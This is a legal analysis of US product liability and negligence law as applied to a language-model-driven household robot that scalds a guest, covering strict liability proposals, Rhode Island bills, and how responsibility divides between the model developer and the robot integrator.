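An integrator could therefore pass every test in ISO's 2020 methods without checking what its robot does when an instruction could refer to either of two objects. Its certificates would be good evidence that it took care over hot surfaces and toppling, but very little evidence that it took care over language. Anna's lawyer should ask the integrator's safety engineer which test covered how the robot interprets instructions.

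### Failure to test, and whether it caused the burn

If the integrator never tested ambiguous orders, many American courts would not let Anna sue it for that alone. In *Viguers v. Philip Morris* (2003), a cigarette case, a Pennsylvania appeals court refused to recognize a separate claim for negligent failure to test. Courts that take this view reason that the injury comes from a bad design or an inadequate warning that a test might have exposed, rather than from the missing test itself, so they treat the lack of testing as part of a design or warning claim.

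The missing test is still valuable evidence. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that manufacturers are expected to know what an expert would know and must test their products as thoroughly as the dangers require. Without a rule like this, a company could protect itself by not testing. An integrator that never tested its robot could then plead ignorance, while one that tested it, found that it sometimes picked the boiling pot and sold it unchanged would have created Anna's strongest evidence.

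Causation is harder to prove. Anna has to show that a reasonable test would have revealed the problem, that a reasonable firm would then have changed the robot, and that the change would have prevented her burn. Suppose the first two are each 90% likely and the change is the heat check, which stops 80% of scalds. The probability that testing would have prevented her burn is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%. If the likely change would have stopped only 60% of scalds, the probability falls to 49%, just short of "more likely than not". Jurors probably wouldn't do this calculation, but the defence can challenge each step.

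A California appeals court rejected an argument of this kind in *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), which involved silicone breast implants. The court would not hold the manufacturer liable for failing to do long-term studies, because nobody knew what they would have found. Anna can distinguish her case if someone has preserved the model, because her expert can now run the missing test on the same version and find out in days what the integrator would have learned.

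Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that human and AI contributions can become impossible to separate, and that the law should replace the attempt to trace causes with strict liability or no-fault compensation. Their argument is strongest for long exchanges in which a person and a system keep adjusting to each other. Anna's burn followed one short order and one wrong choice of pot, so a court has a reasonable chance of working out what happened.

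The companies' conduct can still be a legal cause of the burn even though the owner's wording was vague. The judge in *Benavides* explained that an injury can have several legal causes, and a company that sells a robot that takes instructions in everyday speech should expect people to speak vaguely.

### Duties after the sale

Anna may have a stronger claim if the integrator learned about the problem after selling the robot. Under section 10 of the third Restatement on products liability, a seller must warn customers after a sale if a reasonable person would. The duty depends on whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk and can identify the people to warn, whether those people are probably unaware of the danger and can act on a warning, and whether the risk justifies the effort. Not every state has adopted this rule.

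An internet-connected robot fits these conditions unusually well. The integrator knows who its customers are and can put a message on every robot within hours. Suppose two owners had reported scalds three months before Anna's, and the integrator had done nothing. The integrator would find it very hard to explain why it had not at least told other owners to keep the robot away from the stove.

Duties to monitor and repair are weaker. The Restatement's comments describe a continuing duty to test and monitor mainly for prescription drugs and medical devices. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered a recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and handled it carelessly. In *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc.* (1995), Michigan's highest court refused to make a manufacturer recall or repair an industrial press it had sold years earlier.

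To recall a press, its manufacturer has to find it and send a mechanic, but an integrator can update thousands of robots at once. The burden in Hand's formula is therefore much smaller for the integrator, and a court might expect more of it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers has even less excuse for not fixing a fault, because it is still supplying the model on the day of the accident. However, an update can introduce new errors, so a company could also be careless if it sends one without testing it.

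Federal law also requires a company that sells consumer products to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The commission can then seek a recall.

Rachum-Twaig goes further and proposes changing the law to require companies to monitor their robots, build in an emergency brake and keep supplying support and patches. If a company did not do so, courts would presume it was negligent. Otherwise, the victim would have to prove carelessness in the usual way.

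If the integrator releases an update that adds a heat check the week after Anna's burn, the federal rules of evidence bar her from using it to prove carelessness or a defect. She could still use it to show that the check was feasible, if the integrator disputes that. The restriction does not cover an update the integrator released before Anna's burn in response to someone else's.

### Judging the owner and the machine

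Andrew Selbst, a law professor, argued in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that negligence law may fail when people rely on AI. People use AI systems partly to find patterns that humans cannot, so a user often cannot tell which output is wrong. Users are also bad at staying alert while a machine does routine work. If a reasonable person could not have caught the error, the user was not careless, and the victim may get no compensation from the user.

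Herbosch answers that deciding to rely on the system at all can be careless. Users know that a system will sometimes be wrong, and they can choose one that suits the task and supervise it sensibly. But he agrees with Selbst about attention, and sees a compelling argument for slightly relaxing the standard of care for people who oversee repetitive work.

Selbst's concern about hidden errors applies less to a kitchen robot than to a medical scan. Anna's host did not need to understand the model to notice the robot walking towards a boiling pot, but was entertaining a guest and may not have been watching. A jury might well excuse a host whose robot had always fetched the right things, but blame one who had seen it confuse two pans the week before. A care home would have less excuse than a private owner because it can train its staff and decide where the robot may work.

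Ryan Abbott, also a law professor, proposed judging the machine instead in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). If a company proved that its machine was generally safer than a reasonable person, the company would no longer face strict product liability. A court would treat the machine's act as if a person had done it, and the company would pay if the act was careless. Abbott wanted to encourage companies to replace people with safer machines. The proposal would suit Anna because she would not have to examine the model's design, and a person who carried boiling water to a guest without asking would clearly be careless.

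The main objection to judging a robot by what a sensible person would do is that machines and people make different mistakes. A robot might scald far fewer guests than human helpers do, but only through errors that no sensible person would make. Its manufacturer would then pay for nearly every accident, which is close to strict liability. Abbott suggests eventually comparing machines with other machines, but there are still few household robots to compare.

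Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard may be easier for a jury to apply, because it concerns whether the developer built in particular safeguards. For example, before taking any high-risk action, including one that affects a third party, the system must describe it and get the user's confirmation. A robot that carried boiling water to Anna without this confirmation would fail the standard. But the standard still depends on the robot recognizing that the pot is hot, so a developer could technically comply by including a confirmation step that never runs when needed. No court appears to have adopted either proposal, and for now Anna would have to prove that a person or a company was careless.

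## Deciding whether anyone should pay without proof of a defect or carelessness

Some accidents would happen even if every company and owner did everything the law requires. In the earlier estimate, the question-and-heat check prevents eight of the ten scalds caused by the integrator's fleet. Two guests would still be burned, and neither could name a worthwhile safeguard that someone had left out. They could recover damages only under some form of strict liability, a term that American lawyers use for at least four different rules.

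### Manufacturing defects, animals and employees

The rule on manufacturing defects could cover a robot with a cracked wrist joint, but it seldom covers a misreading, because every unit runs the same model.

The keeper of a wild animal pays for harm that comes from the dangerous nature of its kind, even if the animal had always been gentle. The keeper of a domestic animal pays only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the animal had an unusual dangerous tendency. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) notes that this is sometimes described as giving every dog "one free bite", although statutes in many states now make owners pay for the first bite too. A court would have to extend these rules to robots by analogy.

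If Anna's host had already seen the robot confuse a hot pan with a cold one, the host would be in much the same position as the owner of a dog that has bitten someone. But the robot's mistake is evidence about all 50,000 robots with the same model, not just that one. The rule would also make the host pay, even though the host cannot change the model. Lior rejects the analogy for other reasons. It is hard to say whether a given robot is "wild" or "domesticated", and animals are unpredictable because they have their own needs, whereas people build robots for a purpose.

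An employer pays for a tort that an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer took every care. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, report that the law treats AI systems as objects, not persons, wherever it has ruled on the question. A robot therefore cannot be an employee or commit a tort. The rule still covers employees who work with robots. If a remote operator employed by the integrator carelessly steers the arm into someone, the integrator pays.

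Warehouse workers already have no-fault protection that Anna lacks. Nearly every state requires employers to provide workers' compensation, which covers medical treatment and part of an injured worker's lost wages without proof of fault. In exchange, the worker generally cannot sue the employer, but can still sue the robot's manufacturer over a defect.

Lior wants to extend the employer's rule to robots. The robot would count as an agent, and the person or company controlling it would, as the principal, pay for the harm it does. The robot itself would have no rights or duties. But an employer pays only when the employee has done something wrong. If courts kept that condition, Anna would have to show that a person who acted as the robot did would have been careless. She could probably do so, but other victims would get nothing if the robot that injured them had behaved as sensibly as a careful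 person.

In *Machines Without Principals*, Vladeck (2014) doubts that the comparison between machines and agents will last. An employee who ignores instructions and pursues his own business is no longer acting as the employer's agent, and Vladeck thinks the same may become true of machines that set their own priorities. A robot that fetches the wrong pot is far from setting its own priorities.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

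The rule on abnormally dangerous activities would help Anna most, because she would not have to prove a defect or anyone's carelessness. Section 520 of the second Restatement lists six factors for a court to weigh. The table applies them to the integrator's robot and to an imaginary robot that takes spoken orders and places explosive charges on a city demolition site.

| Factor | Household robot | Demolition robot |
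|---|---|---|
| Degree of risk | Low, at about one scald per 5,000 robots over their working lives | High, if it can misread where to put a charge |
| Likely severity | Usually a burn or bruise, occasionally much worse | Deaths and collapsed buildings |
| Whether reasonable care removes the risk | Mostly, since the heat check prevents 80% of scalds | No, because blasting stays dangerous |
| How common the activity is | Uncommon, but probably becoming less so | Uncommon |
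| Whether the place is suitable | Yes, since people need household help at home | No, if people live nearby |
| Whether its value outweighs the danger | Probably, especially for people who cannot lift a kettle | Perhaps, but there may be safer methods |

The robot's rarity is the only factor that clearly favours Anna. The third Restatement reduces the test to two conditions: the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. An ordinary household robot does not meet the first condition. A warehouse robot probably doesn't either, since it works in a place designed for machinery, among people who can be trained to avoid it. Vladeck rules out this approach for driverless cars because they are likely to be far less hazardous than the cars they replace.

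The demolition robot probably qualifies, but mainly because blasting is abnormally dangerous whoever does it. To qualify because of the danger from the robot itself, a robot would have to be capable of badly hurting bystanders and remain hard to control even after its makers had taken all reasonable care. A heavy humanoid running an experimental model in a crowded railway station might qualify.

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, would apply the rule to developing frontier AI (the most advanced models) because nobody fully understands these systems. If a court agreed and the robot used such a model, Anna might have a claim against the developer. But the rule covers only harm that results from whatever makes the activity abnormally dangerous. Weil is most concerned about catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon, and a court could reasonably treat a mix-up over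 two pots as an ordinary product accident. No American court appears to have adopted his argument.

### Whether victims can prove fault

The existing rules probably don't cover Anna's burn, so she would need a new rule. Vladeck proposes strict liability "completely uncoupled from notions of fault" for driverless-car accidents where it would be unreasonable to blame the car's design or manufacture.

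In Lior's example, a pedestrian named Mrs Arnold darts in front of a driverless car. Its designers programmed it to avoid hitting people even if it has to steer into a wall, but it brakes gently and hits her. She would probably need an engineer and an economist to prove that the design was defective, and the manufacturer would bring its own experts. Lior adds that even the creators of such a system cannot fully explain its decisions.

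Vladeck concedes that there may be no such cases, because courts can infer a defect when a product keeps failing in the same way. Toyota received more than 60,000 complaints about cars that accelerated suddenly. Engineers could not identify a specific defect, but an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million in one case, and Toyota then moved to settle about 400 other injury claims. Dickinson (2026) uses the same litigation in *Law Proofing the Future* to argue that general tort law can handle opaque technology. Anna may be better placed than the Toyota drivers because she can replay the instruction. Casey also expects detailed machine records to make fault easier to infer.

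Difficulty of proof is also a better reason to make proof easier, for example through a rebuttable presumption like Beglinger's, than to stop requiring it. A presumption would not help Anna if complete records showed that nobody had done anything wrong. Dickinson thinks she should then recover nothing, because tort law compensates people for wrongs, not for every accident. But he accepts that true strict liability is a "viable path" for physical injuries caused by AI.

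### Whether the companies control the risk

Lior argues that victims cannot protect themselves from a harmful AI system, while the principal can prevent accidents, insure against them and decide how much to use the system. Anna, who was only visiting a friend, could not have protected herself. The companies chose the model, the sensors and the standing instructions.

However, the host controlled part of the risk by choosing the words and leaving water on the boil. If the companies paid for every scald, owners would have less reason to be careful. *Liability for Robots*, an economic analysis, suggests "manufacturer residual liability", under which the manufacturer pays only if neither the operator nor the victim was negligent, so both still have a reason to take care.

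The companies also share control with each other. Vladeck points out that the parts most likely to fail undetectably may come from suppliers, and thinks it may be unfair for the manufacturer to pay alone. He would adapt a doctrine called common enterprise liability to make all the companies that helped create the machine jointly liable, without anyone having to establish which part had failed. Anna would not have to wait while the developer and the integrator argued at length over who was responsible, but one of them might pay for the other's mistake.

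### Whether the companies can spread the cost

A manufacturer that must pay for injuries without proof of a defect or carelessness can add the expected cost to its prices. The two scalds that the heat check fails to prevent would cost $800,000, or $16 for each of the 50,000 robots. Without this rule, the two injured people would each lose $400,000. Vladeck thinks it is fair for those who benefit from a new product to share the cost of its unexplained accidents, and he would rather see money go to injured people than to lawyers and experts.

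Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, is more sceptical. He argues that mainstream tort theory, which relies on companies' liability insurance to compensate victims, is biased towards strict liability. A bad update may cause all robots with the same model to start making the same mistake, which is one reason to worry about insurance. If an update caused one in 100 of an integrator's 50,000 robots to scald someone, the integrator would face 500 claims totalling $200 million, or $4,000 per robot. A small company could not pay that, and an insurer might refuse to cover it.

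In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes requiring insurance for potentially dangerous AI systems. A developer that could neither buy affordable cover nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not release its system. Dickinson would rather people insured themselves against accidents that are nobody's fault. Anna's health insurance, if she had any, would pay for much of her treatment but would not compensate her for pain or lost earnings.

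### Whether full payment encourages hidden precautions

Courts examine only a narrow range of decisions when deciding whether someone was negligent. Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or the driver could have taken a smaller car. Likewise, a jury is unlikely to find the integrator careless because it didn't fund research into ambiguous orders or wait another year before letting its robots into kitchens. If the integrator had to pay for every scald, even when it hadn't been careless, it would have a reason to consider both.

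This is probably the best argument for a no-fault rule, because it applies even when the victim has perfect evidence. Weil adds that strict liability is easier for courts to administer because they don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a technical field. A commenter on the 2026 forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues that negligence law can discourage companies from studying their own risks, since the results may be used as evidence against them.

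The rule could also discourage companies from selling robots that make homes safer. Suppose again that human helpers would have scalded 25 people in the time the robots scalded ten. The integrator would pay $4 million for those ten injuries and receive nothing for preventing the other 15. Weil responds that liability should deter only products whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidize benefits to the wider public. That is sensible in principle, but a legislature could easily adopt the liability without the subsidy. How much more the integrator would spend on safety also depends on what the extra precautions cost.

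### Whether robots need a rule of their own

Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, argues against applying strict liability to all AI, because an AI treadmill is much less dangerous than an AI demolition robot and because negligence and product liability have long dealt with new technologies. He would use specific legislation for potentially catastrophic activities, and insurance for most harm that is not legally wrongful. He also thinks no current theory of tort law can justify a separate system for AI.

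For example, if a careful human helper next door tripped over a cat and spilled boiling water on a guest, that guest would recover nothing, while Anna would recover $400,000 for the same burn because a robot spilled the water. Dickinson makes a similar complaint about technology-specific laws in general, that they can regulate one way of doing something while leaving nearly identical conduct alone.

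*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, offers a reason for the difference. It argues that people owe each other a kind of care that requires noticing and understanding the situation. Someone who delegates that care to a machine incapable of it has let others down, even if delegating was reasonable, and should compensate anyone the machine hurts. This argument applies better to a robot that looks after a frail patient than to one that fetches pots. It might also justify strict liability in too many cases, since people have delegated work to unperceptive machines for centuries without becoming strictly liable for every accident.

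Tort law already treats some identical injuries differently. A person hit by a rock from a careful blasting operation can recover damages, but a person hit by a careful driver usually can't. The difference depends on how dangerous the activity is, so Henderson's objection is much stronger against a rule for all AI than against a rule for an unusually dangerous type of robot. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey also expect different uses of AI to need different rules, including strict liability for some.

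Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes a federal compensation scheme for certain AI injuries, modelled on workers' compensation. An agency would award benefits from a fixed schedule, and victims would lose the right to sue under state tort law for injuries the scheme covered. Anna might receive less than $400,000, but she would probably get the money sooner. Rachum-Twaig finds both strict liability and no-fault insurance inadequate for AI robots, which is partly why he prefers the monitoring and patching duties described earlier.

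### The Rhode Island bills

No American legislature appears to have enacted a no-fault rule for robots, but Rhode Island has considered one. State senator Victoria Gu, a sponsor, told What's Up Newp (2025) that the legislation dealt with harm that an AI system causes and that "the user never intended".

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) would have applied only to very large models, generally those that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and to versions built from them. A smaller model made only for controlling robots could have fallen outside it. Developers would have been liable to people other than the user, such as Anna, if the model did something that would have been a tort or a crime had a human done it. The claim would have failed if the user or an intermediary, such as the integrator, could reasonably have anticipated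 the model's conduct. BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists the Senate version as dead on 20 June 2025.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) drops the size limit and expressly covers systems that influence physical environments. It would make developers liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised", and an integrator that fine-tunes a model (trains it further) would count as a developer. The bill keeps the human comparison, so its rule is closer to an employer's liability than to the rule for blasting. The developer would not be liable if the harmful conduct resulted from negligence by the user or by an intermediary that modified the system. In the original boiling-pot case, the developer could therefore avoid liability by showing that the integrator had carelessly left out the heat check.

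The 2026 bill could leave Anna worse off than she is now. A developer would have an absolute defence, including against claims under existing law, if its model had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. If the robot had behaved as carefully as a person would, but a $25 sensor would have prevented the burn, Anna might have a design-defect claim against the developer today. The bill would take that claim away. The equivalent defence in the 2025 version applied only to the new strict liability.

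The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), which represents 6,280 businesses, opposed the bill in March. Its letter refers to harm to "non-users", a limit in the 2025 version but not in the 2026 text. BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026) showed the bill still in committee in April, and it may have advanced or died since.

### Anna's burn when every safeguard was in place

Now suppose the integrator had installed the heat check and tested it thoroughly. Even the best sensors available sometimes miss a hot pot through thick steam, and Anna's robot missed this one, so it carried the boiling water to her without asking for confirmation. The robot had never confused two pots before, so the host had no reason to watch it.

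Under current US law, Anna would probably lose in most states. Nobody was careless, no reasonable alternative design would have prevented the burn, her robot matched its specification, and it was not engaged in an abnormally dangerous activity. Her best chance would be in a state where she could use the consumer-expectations test, because jurors might still decide that an ordinary consumer would expect a robot not to do this. She could also argue that the robot malfunctioned, though Geistfeld worries that this argument could cover far too many AI accidents. If both arguments failed, Anna would bear any loss that insurance didn't cover. Many American home insurance policies cover a guest's medical bills without proof of fault, but often only up to a few thousand dollars.

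If a no-fault rule like Vladeck's were extended from cars to robots, she would recover the full $400,000. She would have to prove only that the robot had burned her, and the developer and the integrator would be jointly liable. Lior's rule would also compensate her, but the court would first have to identify the principal, who might be the host who gave the order.

The 2026 Rhode Island bill would probably make the developer pay. A person who took a pot off a lit stove would know it was hot, so a jury could easily find a human careless for doing what the robot did. The 2025 version might not have helped her, because the integrator knew its sensor sometimes missed hot pots and could have anticipated the accident.

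## Dividing responsibility between the model developer and the integrator

The integrator and the developer each have a reason to blame the other for Anna's burn. The integrator is in the weaker position. It sold a finished robot, which is plainly a product, and the seller of a finished product is liable for its defects even if another company made the faulty part. The developer, unlike the integrator, can argue that its model is not a product and that it supplied only a component.

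### Whether a model is a product

Section 19 of the third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, plus other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. A model is not tangible, so a developer could argue that Anna has to prove negligence.

The closest robot case is *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd* (2021), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan. Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at a factory that made trailer hitches. An affiliated company, Flex-N-Gate, had bought robots from the manufacturer FANUC and hired Prodomax, the integrator, to build them into automated assembly lines.

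On 7 July 2015, a robot apparently got stuck while reaching over a lowered wall between two zones of the line. Holbrook should have entered the second zone through its door, which would have shut that zone down, but she climbed over the wall. Sensors then seem to have registered an empty space where there was already a hitch, and a robot from a third zone brought in another hitch and crushed her head. Within hours, new programming shut down the whole line whenever anyone opened a door.

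Her husband sued, arguing that Prodomax and Flex-N-Gate were negligent because the original programming shut down only one zone at a time. Judge Hala Jarbou ruled that he could not bring an ordinary negligence claim. Michigan's product liability statute covers "any and all component parts" of a product, and the robots could not have moved without the programming. She also accepted that the programming was part of the assembly line's design, even if it was not itself a product.

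The defendants had wanted this ruling because the Michigan statute replaces ordinary negligence claims and caps damages. Anna's lawyer should check the state's statute before arguing that the model is a product. Flex-N-Gate left the case because both sides agreed that it had neither made nor sold the line.

Prodomax also argued that Holbrook had misused the line. Under Michigan law, misuse protects a manufacturer only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Jarbou found that Prodomax had foreseen the climbing, because its engineering manager testified that the walls were meant to stop people from crossing between zones. The lowered wall was only 37 inches above a platform. Jarbou let the product liability claims against Prodomax continue.

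The decision is less helpful against a model developer. Alexander and Stegmaier, two lawyers writing from the defence side, point out that Jarbou never directly ruled that the programming alone was a product. The programming was also conventional and written for one assembly line, whereas a developer may sell the same model for thousands of uses. Jarbou also did not decide whether FANUC was responsible as a supplier, because the parties had agreed to drop the company from the case in June 2021.

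In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered the liability of a language model's supplier, although no robot was involved. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, had become attached to chatbots that imitated fictional characters on the Character.AI app. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google.

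In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for complaints about ideas expressed in the conversations. Anna should meet this test because a robot's movement hurt her, not anything it told her.

Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had supplied a component. Garcia alleged that Google employees had invented and first built the underlying model, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing services. Google would have supplied nothing if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had already made public. A Google spokesperson denied Garcia's claim, saying that the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over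 Teen's Suicide*.

At that stage, Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true. The ruling therefore mainly helps Anna argue that a similar claim should be allowed to proceed.

She might need that claim if the integrator cannot pay. Character Technologies is an example of this risk. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI went bankrupt in October after lawsuits over the deaths of minors and trouble earning revenue.

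How a developer supplies its model may also affect whether a court treats the model as a product. A copy that the integrator downloads and installs in every robot looks much like any other part. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers and answers requests has a better argument that it provides a service. If a court agreed, Anna would have to prove that the developer was careless.

### The component-parts rule

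If the model is a product, section 5 of the third Restatement gives Anna two ways to hold its developer liable. She can show that the model was defective in itself and that the defect caused her burn. Or she can show that the developer substantially participated in integrating the model into the robot's design, that the integration made the robot defective, and that this defect caused her burn.

The rule exists because a supplier usually has no say in what its customers build. In a case the Tennessee court quoted when adopting the rule, a federal appeals court worried that suppliers would otherwise have to hire experts to examine machines they had no role in developing.

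*Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation*, a 2001 decision of the Supreme Court of Tennessee, concerned an injury on a line of metal presses in a Memphis microwave-oven factory. Each Komatsu press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that shut down the line if anything broke it. On the last press, the factory's layout put a robotic unloader in the path of the beam, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. McArthur Davis reached in to remove a piece of scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed Davis's hand, severing three fingers and half his thumb.

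Davis's own expert criticized the line as a whole, not the press by itself. The federal trial court ruled for Komatsu. On appeal, the federal judges asked Tennessee's highest court whether state law included a component-parts rule. The Tennessee court adopted section 5 but did not decide whether Komatsu had participated enough to be liable.

The Texas Court of Appeals did apply the rule in *Toshiba International Corporation v. Shannon Henry and Teresa Henry* (2004). Toshiba had sold the aluminium company Alcoa an inverter, a device that controls a motor's speed. Alcoa used it to run a machine that wound up scrap metal, and designed the control panel itself. A single switch on the panel selected slow or fast. If the switch failed to make contact, the inverter received the signal for fast even though the operator had chosen slow.

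The machine had started too fast ten or twelve times before it startled Shannon Henry, who caught his trousers in hydraulic lines and fell. A jury awarded him and his wife $430,610. The appeals court reversed the award because Toshiba's inverter had worked as designed and Toshiba had taken no part in designing the machine. Toshiba had supplied a 46-page manual with wiring instructions and a telephone number for questions, but this did not make it responsible. The negligence claim also failed because there was no defect for which Toshiba was responsible.

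A developer would probably cite *Toshiba* first, but the comparison works only for some errors. The inverter correctly followed a bad signal. A language model does the same if the speech software writes "pot" when the owner said "pan". In Anna's case, the owner's words reached the model correctly and the model chose the wrong pot, so the component itself made the mistake. The developer would have to argue that an occasional mistake of this kind does not make a model defective.

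### When a model is defective in itself

Every model sometimes misunderstands people, so a misunderstanding does not by itself make a model defective. Under the risk-utility test, Anna would need to identify a reasonable alternative design for the model, separate from the designs she proposes for the robot.

The missing heat check is a poor basis for a claim against the developer. As the court in *Toshiba* explained, a component seller is not liable for leaving out a safety feature that only one particular use requires. The same model might run a parcel-sorting robot, which has little need to detect boiling water. But asking which object the speaker means is useful in almost any robot. So Anna should blame the integrator for the missing heat check and the developer for a model that asks too rarely.

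The developer's responsibility depends partly on what it sold the model for. If it sold a general chatbot model, choosing between two pots was a small part of what buyers expected, and a wrong guess in a conversation usually does little harm. The same guess is much harder to excuse in a model advertised for planning robots' actions, such as the Google model that Yeke and colleagues found seldom questioned faulty orders.

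Since better prompting largely fixed that problem, the developer could argue that its model was sound and the integrator set it up badly. Anna would answer that if the developer knew of the better prompt, it could have built it in. Her argument is stronger if the developer never told its customers about the prompt, since a component seller must give reasonable instructions and warnings about its product's general risks.

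Replaying the order could help distinguish a faulty model from faulty integration. Suppose the model chooses the boiling pot in 70 of 1,000 replays with the integrator's standing instructions, but in only five of 1,000 when an expert substitutes the instructions the developer recommends. The model can then handle the order, and the integrator's instructions are more likely to be the defect.

If the number stays near 70 with the recommended instructions but falls to five when the expert substitutes a similarly priced rival model, that is good evidence that the developer's model was defective. If either change alone would have brought the number down to five, Anna has a case against both companies, because each left out a different precaution that would probably have prevented her burn.

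The expert should repeat these tests in other kitchens and with other orders, because a model that does badly only in Anna's exact scene may still be the best one available.

### How much help makes a developer responsible

The official comments on section 5 give examples of substantial participation by a supplier: designing a component specifically for the finished product, helping to change the product so that the component fits, or playing a large part in choosing which component to use. Building a part to the buyer's specifications does not count, and neither does technical advice by itself.

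No court appears to have applied these examples to a language model in a robot. The table gives the likeliest answers.

| What the developer does | Substantial participation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a manual and runs a support line | No | This is general technical help |
| Shrinks the model to meet the integrator's size and speed limits | Probably not | The integrator wrote the specification |
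| Reads the integrator's test results and suggests a rule about hot objects | Probably not | The integrator decides whether to follow the advice |
| Tests the robot jointly and can delay its launch | Possibly | The developer shares control over the finished robot |
| Fine-tunes the model on recordings from this robot | Probably | The model is designed to work as part of this robot |
| Decides which safety checks the robot runs | Yes | The developer is helping to design the robot |

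Fine-tuning is probably the hardest of these to classify. The developer could rely on *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), which Conway cited in *Garcia*. In *Bearint*, a seat manufacturer had designed its seats with the carmaker Saturn, but a federal court in Florida did not consider this enough, because most components are designed to work inside a finished product. Anna could reply that a car seat does not control where the car goes. When a developer trains a vision-language-action model on one robot's cameras and joints, it shapes most of what that robot does.

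The rule may discourage developers from helping with safety. A developer that joins the integrator's tests and learns about the boiling pot could become liable, while one that sends a manual and never asks about the robot might not. The exception for advice reduces this problem, and courts could reduce it further by treating joint testing as advice unless the developer also controls the design. A developer that participates is still liable only if the integration made the robot defective, so testing that makes the robot safer also makes a claim less likely.

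The usual reason for protecting suppliers is also weaker when the model runs on the developer's servers. A company that makes inverters never sees its customers' machines at work. The developer in Anna's case may have received the owner's words and a picture of the stove seconds before the robot moved. Probably no one there watches those requests, and privacy terms may limit what the developer can keep. But it could program the model to recognize when it is controlling a robot near people and to ask more questions then.

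### Four versions of the boiling-pot case

In each version, the robot had no heat check, and Anna can use that to prove the robot had a design defect.

If one company makes both the model and the robot, as Figure does, it cannot use the component-parts rule to avoid liability. It sold the finished robot, so it doesn't matter to Anna whether the defect came from the training or the missing sensor. She would also have only one company to ask for the records. The company would probably be liable, and could reduce what it pays only by blaming the owner or a supplier of another part.

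Suppose instead that the integrator buys access to a general-purpose model through an interface and writes its own standing instructions. The integrator would probably be the only company liable, because the developer supplied a multi-purpose component with the usual documentation and had no role in designing the robot. Anna could still win against the developer by showing that rival models available at the time handled such orders much better. Her chances would improve if the developer had marketed the interface to robot companies.

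In the third version, the developer sells a model made for robots and spends six months with the integrator tuning it on this robot. Both companies would probably be liable. The developer's engineers saw the robot carrying pots and helped decide how it should respond to orders, so the developer would struggle to argue that it had no responsibility for the missing heat check. The engineers' emails and test reports would show how far their work went beyond advice. If the developer only delivered a tuned model and the integrator made every decision about safety checks, the developer might still avoid liability.

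In the last version, anyone can download the model's weights (its trained parameters), and the integrator fine-tunes them on its own recordings, many of which show the robot fetching a pot from the stove. The integrator would probably be liable alone, at least if the fine-tuning caused the mistake. An expert can check this fairly easily by running the recorded scene through the original weights. If the original model selects the boiling pot twice in 1,000 replays and the fine-tuned version does so 70 times, the integrator introduced nearly all of the problem. The cup experiment by Fang and colleagues showed that very little training is enough to create a tendency like this.

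If the original weights also chose the boiling pot 70 times, Anna would have a claim against the developer, because the defect was already in them before the changes. Her claim might still fail, because Section 5 applies only to those "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing" components. A company that gives away weights to attract customers for its other services may qualify, but a university laboratory that posts them for other researchers probably does not.

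### What the companies' contract can change

The developer and the integrator usually try to agree in advance on how to divide responsibility. Their contract may include an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover certain losses of the other, and may limit how much one can claim from the other. The developer's usage policy may also forbid some uses.

These contract terms don't bind Anna, because she didn't agree to them. Her tort claim rests on duties that the law imposes on the companies regardless of what they have promised each other. Even if the integrator has agreed to cover all claims against the developer, she can still sue the developer. The developer would have to pay any judgment against it and then claim the money from the integrator, and it would bear the loss if the integrator were bankrupt.

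Suppose Anna recovers the full $400,000 from the integrator. The developer had promised to cover losses caused by faults in its model, but only up to the fees the integrator paid in the previous year, which were $60,000. Even if the model was entirely at fault, the integrator recovers $60,000 under the contract and bears the other $340,000. A small integrator may have little power to negotiate a better limit, but it should at least compare the limit with the cost of one serious injury and check whether the indemnity covers injuries at all, since many indemnities that AI developers advertise are for copyright claims.

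A developer's usage policy could affect Anna's case indirectly. Meta's policy for its Llama 3 models, for example, bans using them to operate heavy machinery or transportation technologies. A developer that had banned all control of physical machines would argue that its model was never meant for a robot and that the developer could not have expected a robot using it to burn someone.

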